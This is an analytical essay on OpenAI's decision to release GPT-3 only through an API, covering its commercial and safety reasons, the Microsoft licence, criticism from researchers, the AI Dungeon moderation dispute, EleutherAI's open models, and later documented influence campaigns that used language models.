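Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described eight models, the largest of which they called GPT-3. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many. Training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for GPT-2. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second.)

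Few-shot learning, the ability named in the paper's title, made GPT-3 commercially interesting. A user puts some worked examples of a task in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. The prompt can hold up to 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's parameters.

On WebQuestions, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 14% of the questions correctly with only an instruction, 25% with one example and 42% with many. Google's T5 scored 37% after fine-tuning for the test. On LAMBADA, where GPT-2 had scored 63%, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% with examples, which showed that the answer should be a single word.

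This ability depended on the model's size. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy on LAMBADA by almost 20 percentage points. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* describes few-shot learning as mostly absent in GPT-2.

GPT-3 still had obvious weaknesses. Brown and colleagues reported that it contradicted itself in long passages and struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Even when given examples, it did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences used a word in the same sense.

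Few-shot learning also made an API a much better substitute for the weights. Developers normally fine-tuned their own copy of GPT-1 or BERT for each task, which was easiest if they could download the model. GPT-3's customers could adapt it by changing the prompt, so one model on OpenAI's machines could sort emails for one company and write stories for another. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Vanian that customers would need "no machine learning expertise". OpenAI did not list few-shot learning among its reasons for choosing an API, but the product would have been far less attractive without it.

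### Revenue

OpenAI gave its three reasons in a Q&A below the launch post, and they probably date from the launch in June 2020. The version now on its website is dated 18 September 2020, so some of it may have been added after June. However, a blog's copy from 31 July, Symmetrical Data Security's *OpenAI API* (2020), contains the same three reasons in the same words. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) also reported on launch day that sales would help fund OpenAI's research, safety and policy work.

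Of the three reasons, only revenue could justify keeping the weights closed if the other two failed. If OpenAI had published them, any cloud company could have sold access to GPT-3 without paying to train it. Delaying publication would have solved this problem only if the delay had lasted until GPT-3 stopped earning much. This does not settle whether the public should accept such a reason, particularly from an organisation that had once promised not to "keep information private for private benefit".

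OpenAI could have protected its sales and still given the weights to universities under a contract that banned commercial use, as it had done with the larger GPT-2 models in 2019. Few of those universities would otherwise have been major customers.

The first prices suggest that OpenAI had a valuable product to protect. *The GPT-3 Family*, a catalogue on the website LifeArchitect, lists a September 2020 plan that cost $50 per million tokens for the first two million and $80 per million after that. At those rates, a hundred pages of 500 words, or roughly 67,000 tokens, would have cost about $3 to $5. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages used a few cents' worth of electricity. OpenAI also had to pay for processors, staff and the original training, so the difference was not all profit.

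### The cost of running the model

OpenAI argued that its models were so large and took so much expertise to run that only larger companies could benefit from them directly. An API would let smaller organisations use them too.

GPT-3's size was a real obstacle to running it. Its weights take up about 350 gigabytes, compared with about 3 for GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia's V100 processors, which have at most 32 gigabytes of memory each, so a user would have needed at least 11 of them just to load the model. Brown and colleagues called models of this size "expensive and inconvenient" to run.

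But OpenAI could have offered an API for this reason and still published the weights. Small businesses would have used the API, while universities with large computing clusters could have studied the model directly. Cloud companies could also have run GPT-3 for customers who lacked the hardware, which would have solved the problem of access but reduced OpenAI's revenue.

The argument also does not apply to the smaller models that OpenAI offered through the API. The API's models were named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. OpenAI did not initially give their sizes, so EleutherAI estimated them by running standard tests through the API and comparing the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. Curie's perplexity on LAMBADA was 4.00, the same as the published figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Davinci's was 2.97, against 3.00 for the full GPT-3.

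| Model in the GPT-3 paper | Memory at two bytes per parameter | Likely name in the API |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.25 GB | |
| 350M | 0.7 GB | Ada |
| 760M | 1.5 GB | |
| 1.3B | 2.6 GB | Babbage |
| 2.7B | 5.4 GB | |
| 6.7B | 13.4 GB | Curie |
| 13B | 26 GB | |
| 175B | 350 GB | Davinci |

EleutherAI called the match suggestive rather than conclusive. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* later quoted an OpenAI list that gives about the same sizes for Babbage, Curie and Davinci.

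If the estimates are right, Ada needed less than a quarter of the memory of the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download, and Babbage needed slightly less than GPT-2. A home computer could have run either, so their size cannot explain why OpenAI withheld them. They were somewhat better than their size suggests, since Babbage had a perplexity of 5.58 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. So OpenAI may have worried about misuse, and it was also selling access to them.

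Altman returned to the point in 2023, saying that OpenAI had considered publishing GPT-3 but that he doubted many people or companies could host it, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. If he was right, publication would have done less good than its supporters hoped, but also less harm, because people who could not run GPT-3 could have misused it only through somebody else's service.

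### The power to respond to misuse

Finally, OpenAI chose an API because nobody could predict all the uses of its models. It wrote that an API "feels inherently safer" because the company could start with a few users and broaden access over time. OpenAI could not adjust access to a published model if it turned out to be harmful.

The evidence of immediate danger was modest. Brown and colleagues had continued to monitor forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud. Since the spring of 2019, they had seen fewer experiments with language models and no successful use of one. They judged that the threat from people with low or moderate skill was "not immediate". Professional analysts told them of no change in state-backed groups' operations that the analysts could attribute to language models.

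Brown and colleagues were more worried about what a better model would make possible. They called it "a concerning milestone" that people found it hard to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. They also thought unreliability was holding abusers back, because even if a disinformation bot made sense 99% of the time, somebody would have to read its output to catch the other 1%.

OpenAI's case for caution was therefore mainly about uncertainty, as it had been with GPT-2. Uncertainty is a good reason to delay a release, because the developer can use the time to learn. OpenAI could have watched how customers used the API for a year or two, then published the models from smallest to largest. In the launch post and the answers below it, OpenAI did not commit to such a plan or describe what evidence would lead it to publish the weights.

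Misuse is also a weak reason to withhold the weights from carefully chosen researchers. Sharing them under contract carries a risk of leaks, but OpenAI had accepted that risk with GPT-2. For GPT-3, its academic programme offered access through the API. By September 2020, it had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted a "very limited number", giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

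OpenAI's experience running the API supports this reason more strongly than the evidence from 2020 does. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. Some were promoting dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI initially limited the length of the model's answers because it worried about long fake articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

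If copies of GPT-3 had been running on other people's machines, OpenAI could hardly have discovered this and could not have changed the rules for using them. But the report is OpenAI's account of its own policy. The number of people it stopped does not show how many it missed, or how much harm they would have done with the weights.

An October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board suggests that misuse did not remain a decisive objection to release. Altman wrote that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so before Stability AI or another company did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

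The email shows that OpenAI's commercial interest did not always favour closed weights. If a rival was about to give away a similar model, OpenAI could gain by releasing its own first. The email does not prove that the concern in 2020 was insincere, since Altman had two more years of experience by the time of the email.

### How a request passed through the API

OpenAI (2020) described the API as a "text in, text out" interface. Suppose an online shop wants to sort its customers' emails. A programmer writes a prompt containing an instruction, several old emails labelled "refund" or "delivery", and a new email with no label. The shop's software sends the prompt to OpenAI over the internet, along with a key that identifies the shop's account.

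OpenAI's machines run the model on the prompt until the answer is complete or reaches a length limit. OpenAI then sends back the new text, which here might be just the word "refund", and the shop's software files the email accordingly.

OpenAI also advertised a way for customers to fine-tune a model on their own examples, but the fine-tuned model stayed on OpenAI's servers too. Because every request passed through those servers, OpenAI could charge for it and check it for signs of abuse.

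### The controls around the API

OpenAI controlled who could use the API before it had detailed rules about what they could build. It launched the API as a private beta that people had to apply to join. The Next Web reported that the beta would be free for two months. In July, MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. Early users included Reddit, which was exploring whether the API could help with moderation; the legal technology company Casetext; and Latitude, which made the text game AI Dungeon.

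The rules became stricter over the summer, as a comparison of the two versions of OpenAI's answers makes clear:

| | Copy from 31 July 2020 | Version of 18 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the API | People whom OpenAI had individually vetted | Approved customers with approved uses |
| Review before an application went live | Not mentioned | Mandatory |
| Harm that would end a customer's access | "Physical or mental harm" | Physical, emotional or psychological harm, whether caused or intended |
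| Too few safeguards against misuse by the customer's own users | Not mentioned | Also grounds for ending access |

Business Insider's report on the launch quoted the words "physical or mental harm", which is further evidence that the July copy preserves the original text. Accounts that describe mandatory review as part of the June launch are therefore probably mistakenly attributing the September version's terms to it. At launch, OpenAI relied mainly on choosing its users and threatening to cut them off for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing.

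In a production review, OpenAI asked who would use the application, how risky it was, how the customer planned to prevent misuse and how open-ended the application was. A tool that lets anybody generate large amounts of text from any prompt is easier to abuse than one that only summarises a company's own documents. OpenAI suggested ways to make an application safer, such as having a person check the output, limiting its length, filtering it or keeping it to one subject.

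By November 2021 OpenAI also offered customers a free content filter. Their software could run GPT-3's answers through it and discard anything flagged before a user saw it. The company limited how much text each customer could generate and how quickly, which made it harder to send spam in bulk. It later said the limits also helped customers control their spending.

Much of this depended on the customers, because OpenAI reviewed an application before it went live but the customer dealt with the application's users every day. VentureBeat reported that by March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and producing about 4.5 billion words a day. Checking all of this text would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI therefore had to rely on software, on its customers and on spotting suspicious patterns of use.

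### The 2019 warning about easy interfaces

OpenAI had itself identified a danger in this kind of product. In the November 2019 update to their report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that getting consistently convincing text from a language model was still difficult without much human supervision. They thought this difficulty would eventually lead somebody to build "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale", which they called a substantial threat.

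Solaiman and colleagues pointed to two existing tools that had allowed people with little skill to do things that used to require expertise. One was an app for making deepfakes, and the other was LOIC, a program that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. They could not predict when a similar tool for text would appear.

Seven months later, OpenAI launched an API that let people without machine learning expertise use a much stronger model. Few-shot prompts also gave users some of the control over output that people trying to misuse GPT-2 had lacked. An API is easier to misuse than a 350-gigabyte model file for somebody with little skill and no data centre, but the file is more useful to a well-funded group with its own engineers, because nobody can monitor how they use it or cut off their access.

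The comparison with LOIC is limited because anybody could run that program without its makers' permission, while OpenAI chose its customers and could close their accounts. The warning is therefore more a reason to take the API's controls seriously than an objection to the API itself. An API with no vetting, review or monitoring would have been close to what Solaiman and colleagues feared.

Publishing the weights would not have avoided the danger either. After OpenAI released GPT-2, an independent website called Talk to Transformer let anyone use it by typing into a box. If OpenAI had published GPT-3, a company with enough processors could have offered a similar service with the stronger model, and OpenAI could not have required it to screen its users. This is probably the best argument that controlling misuse required closed weights as well as an API. The argument weakens once other developers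 publish comparable models, because a service that doesn't screen its users can run one of those instead.

### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would license GPT-3. Microsoft (2020) said it would "exclusively license" the model. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and did not call the licence exclusive.

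Other companies could still use GPT-3 after OpenAI licensed it to Microsoft. Both announcements stated that OpenAI would continue to offer the model through the API, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Vice (*OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft*) that nothing would change for current or future users. According to GeekWire, only Microsoft received access to GPT-3's code and the technical advances behind it.

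OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the licence terms, as Synced's *Microsoft Gets Exclusive License for OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020) noted, so outsiders could not tell what Microsoft paid or how long the licence would last. News reports mostly referred to "code", but the licence very likely covered the weights too, because OpenAI had already described GPT-3's design in its paper, and without the weights Microsoft would have had to train the model again.

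The deal was closer than the API to OpenAI's July 2019 plan, which was to license technology to Microsoft rather than sell a product. Microsoft used GPT-3 in Power Apps, its tool for building business software, and later offered the model to selected Azure cloud customers, as The Batch's *GPT-3 for All* describes.

The licence also helps in judging OpenAI's three reasons. Microsoft could run GPT-3, and a contract with one large company is easier to enforce than rules for thousands of strangers. But other companies and universities also had enough computing power and could have signed similar contracts. Concern about misuse would have justified vetting them, but not excluding them all. The exclusivity, which critics attacked at once, makes sense mainly because it was commercially valuable to Microsoft, whose money and computers OpenAI needed.

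### The end of the waiting list

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) listed Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries still excluded.

OpenAI attributed the change to better safeguards, including the content filter and a newer series of models that followed instructions more closely. It still reviewed applications before they went live and still banned spam, harassment, deception and political campaigning. It also banned adult content because its systems could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones.

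OpenAI said in 2020 that it would start with a small group and broaden access over time, and it did. The staged release of GPT-2 had ended after nine months with the publication of its weights. After seventeen months, GPT-3 had gone from a private beta to open registration, but its weights were still available only to OpenAI and, most likely, Microsoft.

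## How was the API-only launch of GPT-3 criticised?

Some critics of the API said OpenAI was keeping an important model from researchers, while others said it had given customers access before the model was safe. Both complaints can be right, because in the API's first year OpenAI was sometimes strict with academics and lenient with a favoured customer.

### A research lab with something to sell

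In 2020 the technology blog TechTalks argued that OpenAI had gradually turned from a non-profit laboratory into a company that sells AI services. It warned that serving customers could displace the original mission, because investors expect returns within a few years while human-level AI might take decades. As recently as May 2019, Sam Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI had "no current plans to make revenue".

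TechTalks also noted a change of tone. OpenAI had centred its GPT-2 announcement on the model's dangers, but in July 2020 Altman tweeted that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model made silly mistakes. TechTalks thought he sounded like an executive calming his investors. That reading seems strained, since Altman was talking down a product he was about to charge for, and the GPT-3 paper had discussed misuse at some length.

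OpenAI replied to the general criticism in the Q&A below its launch post. It said that commercial products were one way to secure enough funding and that working with customers would teach it how to deploy more powerful systems safely. The second claim has proved fairly accurate, since running the API changed OpenAI's view of which kinds of misuse to expect. But OpenAI could have learned this while also giving the weights to some universities.

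### Microsoft's privileged access

The criticism grew after Microsoft announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3 on 22 September 2020. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and stepped down as its chairman in 2018, tweeted that week: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft." CNN (2020) noted that nobody outside the two companies knew how exclusive the deal was.

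GeekWire collected reactions in Seattle. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI thought OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI" because it was effectively a for-profit company. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He thought OpenAI had needed to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories and was still working to benefit humanity.

Microsoft presented the licence as a way to democratise AI, because it could build GPT-3 into products that many people would use. Etzioni and Musk understood openness as letting people examine the technology, which a company can refuse to do even if it sells products to millions of them.

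The small firms already building on GPT-3 were mostly calm. Tech Brew (2020) reported that the day of the announcement was a "normal Tuesday" for Alan Walton, chief technology officer of the games company Latitude. Miles Feldstein, whose start-up OthersideAI used GPT-3 to write emails, didn't expect major changes either, but predicted that Microsoft would build a competing tool. His worry was reasonable, because Microsoft could study and adapt the model while OthersideAI could only send it requests.

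OpenAI kept its promise that Microsoft's exclusive licence would not affect customers' access to the API, but the critics were right that Microsoft had privileges nobody else could buy. Musk overstated Microsoft's power over OpenAI when he used the word "captured". An exclusive right to one model does not give a company control of the organisation that made it, and the non-profit's board still governed OpenAI.

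Musk repeated the charge in February 2023, after Microsoft had invested billions more. He called OpenAI a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023). He added that he had named it OpenAI because it was meant to be open source, although its founding announcement had not promised to publish trained models. In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025).

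### What researchers could not examine

In August 2020, two long-standing critics of language models, Marcus and Davis (2020), wrote in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access indefinitely while giving access freely to the media. They called this "a serious breach of scientific ethics". In 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to the same preference for journalists.

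Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to GPT-3, ran Marcus and Davis's experiments. In one, the prompt described a thirsty person drinking cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When they rephrased the problem as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures, it answered correctly. They concluded that users cannot know in advance which wording will work. Establishing this takes many trials, and they said that their indirect access had limited them to a small number.

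OpenAI's answer to such complaints was its academic programme, which at first admitted very few people and favoured research on fairness. The programme grew quickly, and a senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane in late 2020 that more than 15 universities were taking part, compared with four partner institutions for GPT-2. Access was free, and for a couple of weeks one research group used the API more than all but two of OpenAI's customers.

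Researchers inside the programme still could not do everything they wanted. BigScience, a collaboration organised by Hugging Face, objected in 2021 that OpenAI had not designed its models as objects of research, and researchers at Stanford made a similar complaint. Shevlane, who on the whole favours APIs, identifies five limits:

| What OpenAI did not provide | What a researcher could not do |
|---|---|
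| The weights and the model's internal calculations | Find out where the model stores a piece of information |
| A way to edit the weights directly | Alter one part and see which ability suffers |
| The training text | Check whether the model had copied an impressive answer |
| Versions saved during training | See when an ability first appeared |
| Unlimited queries | Run every planned experiment within a monthly quota |

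Connor Leahy told Shevlane about an experiment in which his group trained small programs to recognise qualities such as rudeness from the calculations in a single layer of an open model. The programs performed better on deeper layers, except the last, where their performance collapsed. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have tried this on GPT-3, because the API returned only the model's final output.

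GPT-3 was most celebrated for seeming to do tasks that were not in its training data. Without access to that data, sceptics could not check whether the tasks and their answers had really been absent. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had a deeper objection, which publishing the data would not have resolved. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that she thought it was a basic mistake to rely on datasets too large for people to check by hand.

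Researchers could not be sure how large a model they were testing. One group that measured GPT-3's mathematical ability reported that Ada, the smallest model in the API, had about 2.7 billion parameters. EleutherAI estimated from its tests that Ada had about 350 million, roughly an eighth as many.

An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that these limits mattered less than they seemed to, because researchers still understood so little about small models that they did not need the largest ones to study inner workings. Shevlane also lists many studies that researchers did through the API, mostly on GPT-3's behaviour. Their subjects include its truthfulness, its bias against Muslims and why examples in a prompt help it. Li (2023), in *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*, later argued that the API had steered the whole field towards research on prompts, because that was the research it allowed.

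The worry that a provider could change or remove a model also proved justified. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing computer code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* pointed out that this would make hundreds of academic papers impossible to reproduce. Researchers who had downloaded GPT-2 in 2019 did not face this risk because they had their own copies of the model.

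### One company choosing the users

OpenAI's vetting looked haphazard from outside. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter about being left out and then, the next day, thank OpenAI's chief technology officer for access. Shevlane got access after asking an employee for an interview. People with a public profile or a contact at the company probably got access more easily.

BigDATAwire (2021) reported on a workshop at which many participants wanted OpenAI to correct GPT-3's most harmful biases, while others objected to its taking on that role. Participants also thought OpenAI's lead would last only a few months, and they urged it to set good norms for the field while it could.

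The senior employee told Shevlane that small companies should not be deciding what people may do with technology, but that OpenAI had to decide in the absence of decent regulation. Shevlane adds that an API could make regulation easier. A government can order one provider to block propaganda, and the provider can see what thousands of customers are doing. It would be much harder to enforce the same rule on everyone with a copy of the weights. This is a good argument, but no government was regulating through an API in 2020 and 2021, so the critics were right that OpenAI alone made the decisions.

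### Was access too loose?

In July 2020, Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, raised the opposite objection, calling GPT-3 "unsafe" and writing that the field needed more progress before putting such models into products. He had asked GPT-3 to write tweets from single words such as "Jews", "black" and "women", and he posted the offensive results in the same tweet, which AIhub reproduces.

Altman replied that he shared the concern. According to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020), he said that safety reviews were part of the reason for starting with a closed beta, and that OpenAI had added a toxicity filter, which was on by default. Customers may have been able to turn the filter off, and Fortune (2020) reported in September that it was unclear whether programmers were using such filters. OpenAI sent the magazine a statement pointing to its strict terms of service and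 mandatory review of applications.

The most detailed early test came from the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing in 2019. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, got access to GPT-3 through the academic programme. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training, and the resulting model could write only manifestos. With GPT-3, they put a few examples in the prompt instead.

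McGuffie and Newhouse first asked GPT-3 factual questions about extremist movements, and its answers were mostly accurate and neutral. When they put three slanted questions and answers before the same questions, GPT-3 answered as a believer in the conspiracy theory would. It also imitated forum discussions with several participants and wrote understandable extremist comments in Russian from English instructions. To avoid picking only the best results, they used output from their first or second attempt at each prompt.

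In "The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" (2020), Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to produce extremist text. But they judged the text's potential to radicalise readers by checking it for features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as a strong group identity. They did not show the text to readers, and they recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it.

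The study is weaker evidence that the API was too loosely controlled than it might appear, because OpenAI had approved the research and the experiment therefore tested the model rather than the controls around it. McGuffie and Newhouse described OpenAI's safeguards as strong and mainly feared an unregulated copy of the model. Their findings could therefore support keeping the weights private.

A less formal experiment that summer reflected worse on OpenAI's access controls. Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without access to GPT-3, persuaded a doctoral student to run his prompts. For two weeks he published GPT-3's self-help articles as if a person had written them, and one became the top post on Hacker News. Shevlane reports that Porr stopped by choice, not because OpenAI noticed. OpenAI could not have told from the text of a self-help article that somebody was using it to deceive readers.

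### The AI Dungeon dispute

The controls faced a harder test in 2021 with AI Dungeon, a game by Latitude in which players could type any action and a language model continued the story. The game began in December 2019 with GPT-2 and switched to GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI promoted it as an example of the API's creative potential.

Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that in April a new monitoring system at OpenAI had revealed players generating sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, however, Latitude says that it learned of such stories itself and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them.

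Latitude had little time to build its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which it considered too restrictive for an adventure game. It built its own in a hurry and began testing it on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business. The filter flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and the software banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff also began reading flagged private stories. Many players considered this an invasion of privacy, and a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game made them angrier.

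Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Players found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. After they reported it, the company removed the material and trained a new model. Latitude then found that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe material, so the game could still introduce such content unprompted.

Manual review ended in August 2021, when OpenAI and Latitude reached a compromise. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement that if a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would write the reply instead. Latitude later changed its main supplier. It now leaves private stories unmoderated but still blocks AI Dungeon's models from producing content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

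OpenAI had said that an API would let it respond to misuse, and in this case it did. Players had noticed the same problem when the game ran on GPT-2, but OpenAI had published that model's weights and could not have made Latitude address it.

But the response came about nine months after the game adopted GPT-3, and players had known about the problem for even longer. Wired also found that OpenAI had required most customers to use its filters but had exempted Latitude. The game resembled the open-ended applications that OpenAI's own guidelines described as especially easy to misuse. So Pesenti's objection was largely correct in this case. The compromise also showed that any provider's control is limited, since a customer with a second model can send it whatever the first provider refuses.

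### EleutherAI's open models

Some of the people who objected to closed weights tried to build a replacement. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord. They began with the Google processors that Leahy could still use after his attempt to copy GPT-2. According to EleutherAI (2021), OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training data, so volunteers assembled their own collection, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. The next day the group announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would lend it processors. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave, produce a smaller version of the eventual model that was easier to run, and publish the weights.

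| Model | Released | Parameters | How many times larger GPT-3 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3B and 2.7B | 65 (compared with the 2.7B version) |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6B | 29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20B | 9 |

The makers of the GPT-Neo models had kept them in storage for months because they considered them practice and did not expect much interest, but people downloaded them from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times. GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, the second-largest model in OpenAI's API, so by mid-2021 anyone could download a model comparable to one OpenAI was selling. GPT-J still fell well short of the full GPT-3. Leahy had told The Batch, for its article *Language Models Want to Be Free*, that a full-size model might be ready by August 2021, but a shortage of processors hindered the work and EleutherAI never released one.

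EleutherAI gave three reasons for publishing its models. First, safety researchers needed to look inside large models while they were still fairly harmless, and some abilities appeared only in large models. Second, the GPT-3 paper had already done more than 99% of the damage by showing that the method worked, since well-funded groups could now copy it. Third, restricting access was close to "security theatre", because it was easy for a company to do and didn't stop troll farms. However, the group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

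The first reason is the strongest, and experiments like Leahy's support it. The 99% figure is a guess. The argument behind it is fairly persuasive about governments and large companies, several of which had announced big models by 2021, but it hardly applies to people who could use a finished model but not train one. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. Its difficulty in getting past 20 billion parameters suggests otherwise. OpenAI's controls were patchy, but they affected Latitude's players enough to be more than security theatre.

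The workshop's forecast that others would catch up within a handful of months was also too short for public models. Meta released the first open counterpart at GPT-3's full size in May 2022, nearly two years after the API's launch (Giansiracusa, 2022, *In the Name of Openness*).

Leahy came to accept part of OpenAI's argument about model size. He told Shevlane that people constantly complained that they could not run even the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and he estimated that running GPT-3 would take hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed when Shevlane suggested that an API might in some ways be more open than a model file few people could use.

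## Did the misuse feared in 2019 come about?

In February 2019, OpenAI imagined people using text generators for misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. People have since done all four, mostly with models newer than GPT-2. Most propaganda campaigns that investigators have measured reached small audiences. Some frauds seem to have cost their victims a lot of money, though nobody has measured the total.

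### GPT-2 itself

The clearest known case of someone using GPT-2 to deceive is still Max Weiss's experiment on the Medicaid website. Withholding the larger models could not have stopped him, because he used the 124M model, which OpenAI had published from the start. He fine-tuned it on earlier public comments with code that another programmer had put online for free.

Automated commenting also predated GPT-2. Of the 22 million comments that the US communications regulator received on net neutrality in 2017, analysts later attributed about 96% to simple programs that filled in templates. Weiss's comments followed no template, so GPT-2 made them harder to recognize as automated, but it wasn't needed to produce comments in bulk.

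When OpenAI published the full model that November, it conceded that "we cannot be aware of all threats" (quoted in Sophos, 2019). Anyone who generated spam with GPT-2 on their own computer would have left no record except the text, and OpenAI's best detector was too unreliable to prove that a given message came from GPT-2. Serious abusers probably made little use of GPT-2, because it was hard to control and better models soon became available. The critics who called it nearly harmless were therefore probably right, but the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence for their view.

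### Misleading news

The best evidence about later models concerns DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence campaign. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after it adopted AI in September 2023.

Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles almost word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then began using a language model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators carelessly published some articles with the model's notes about its instructions, one of which was to be cynical about the US government and NATO. One article included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Language models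 often misidentify themselves, so the site may have used one of GPT-3's successors.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before, excluding two slow months just before the change that would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had also changed something else, such as the number of staff.

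The researchers also reported that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i, and H is higher when an article spreads across more topics. The average H per article rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how mixed a typical article was, but a site could also cover many topics through single-topic articles. The wider range of sources is more direct evidence that the site had broadened its coverage.

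To test persuasiveness, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read and rate them. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible in both periods. These results fit an earlier experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), whose method Wack and colleagues largely reused.

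These results mostly support Delip Rao's point that much fake news is simply copied. DCWeekly simply copied articles before it used AI, and its articles became no more persuasive afterwards. AI made the copying harder to trace, since searching for a sentence no longer led to the original. Most of the articles served as a backdrop for a dozen or so invented stories. One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

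A more recent Iranian campaign relied on fluent writing to get past editors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the campaign's operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to help pitch and polish their articles, and published almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world. Middle East Monitor, a British website, ran at least 21. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the DCWeekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

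This case counts against Hugh Zhang's hope that public awareness would protect people from fake text. By 2026 editors knew about text generators, and some published the articles anyway. But Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

### Fake social media posts

OpenAI now publishes regular reports on accounts it has banned. It rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution that measures how far a campaign has spread beyond the accounts that started it. Category 3 means a campaign has reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means mainstream media have picked it up. The table covers six campaigns from three of these reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence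 campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

| Campaign | Report | Main activity | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
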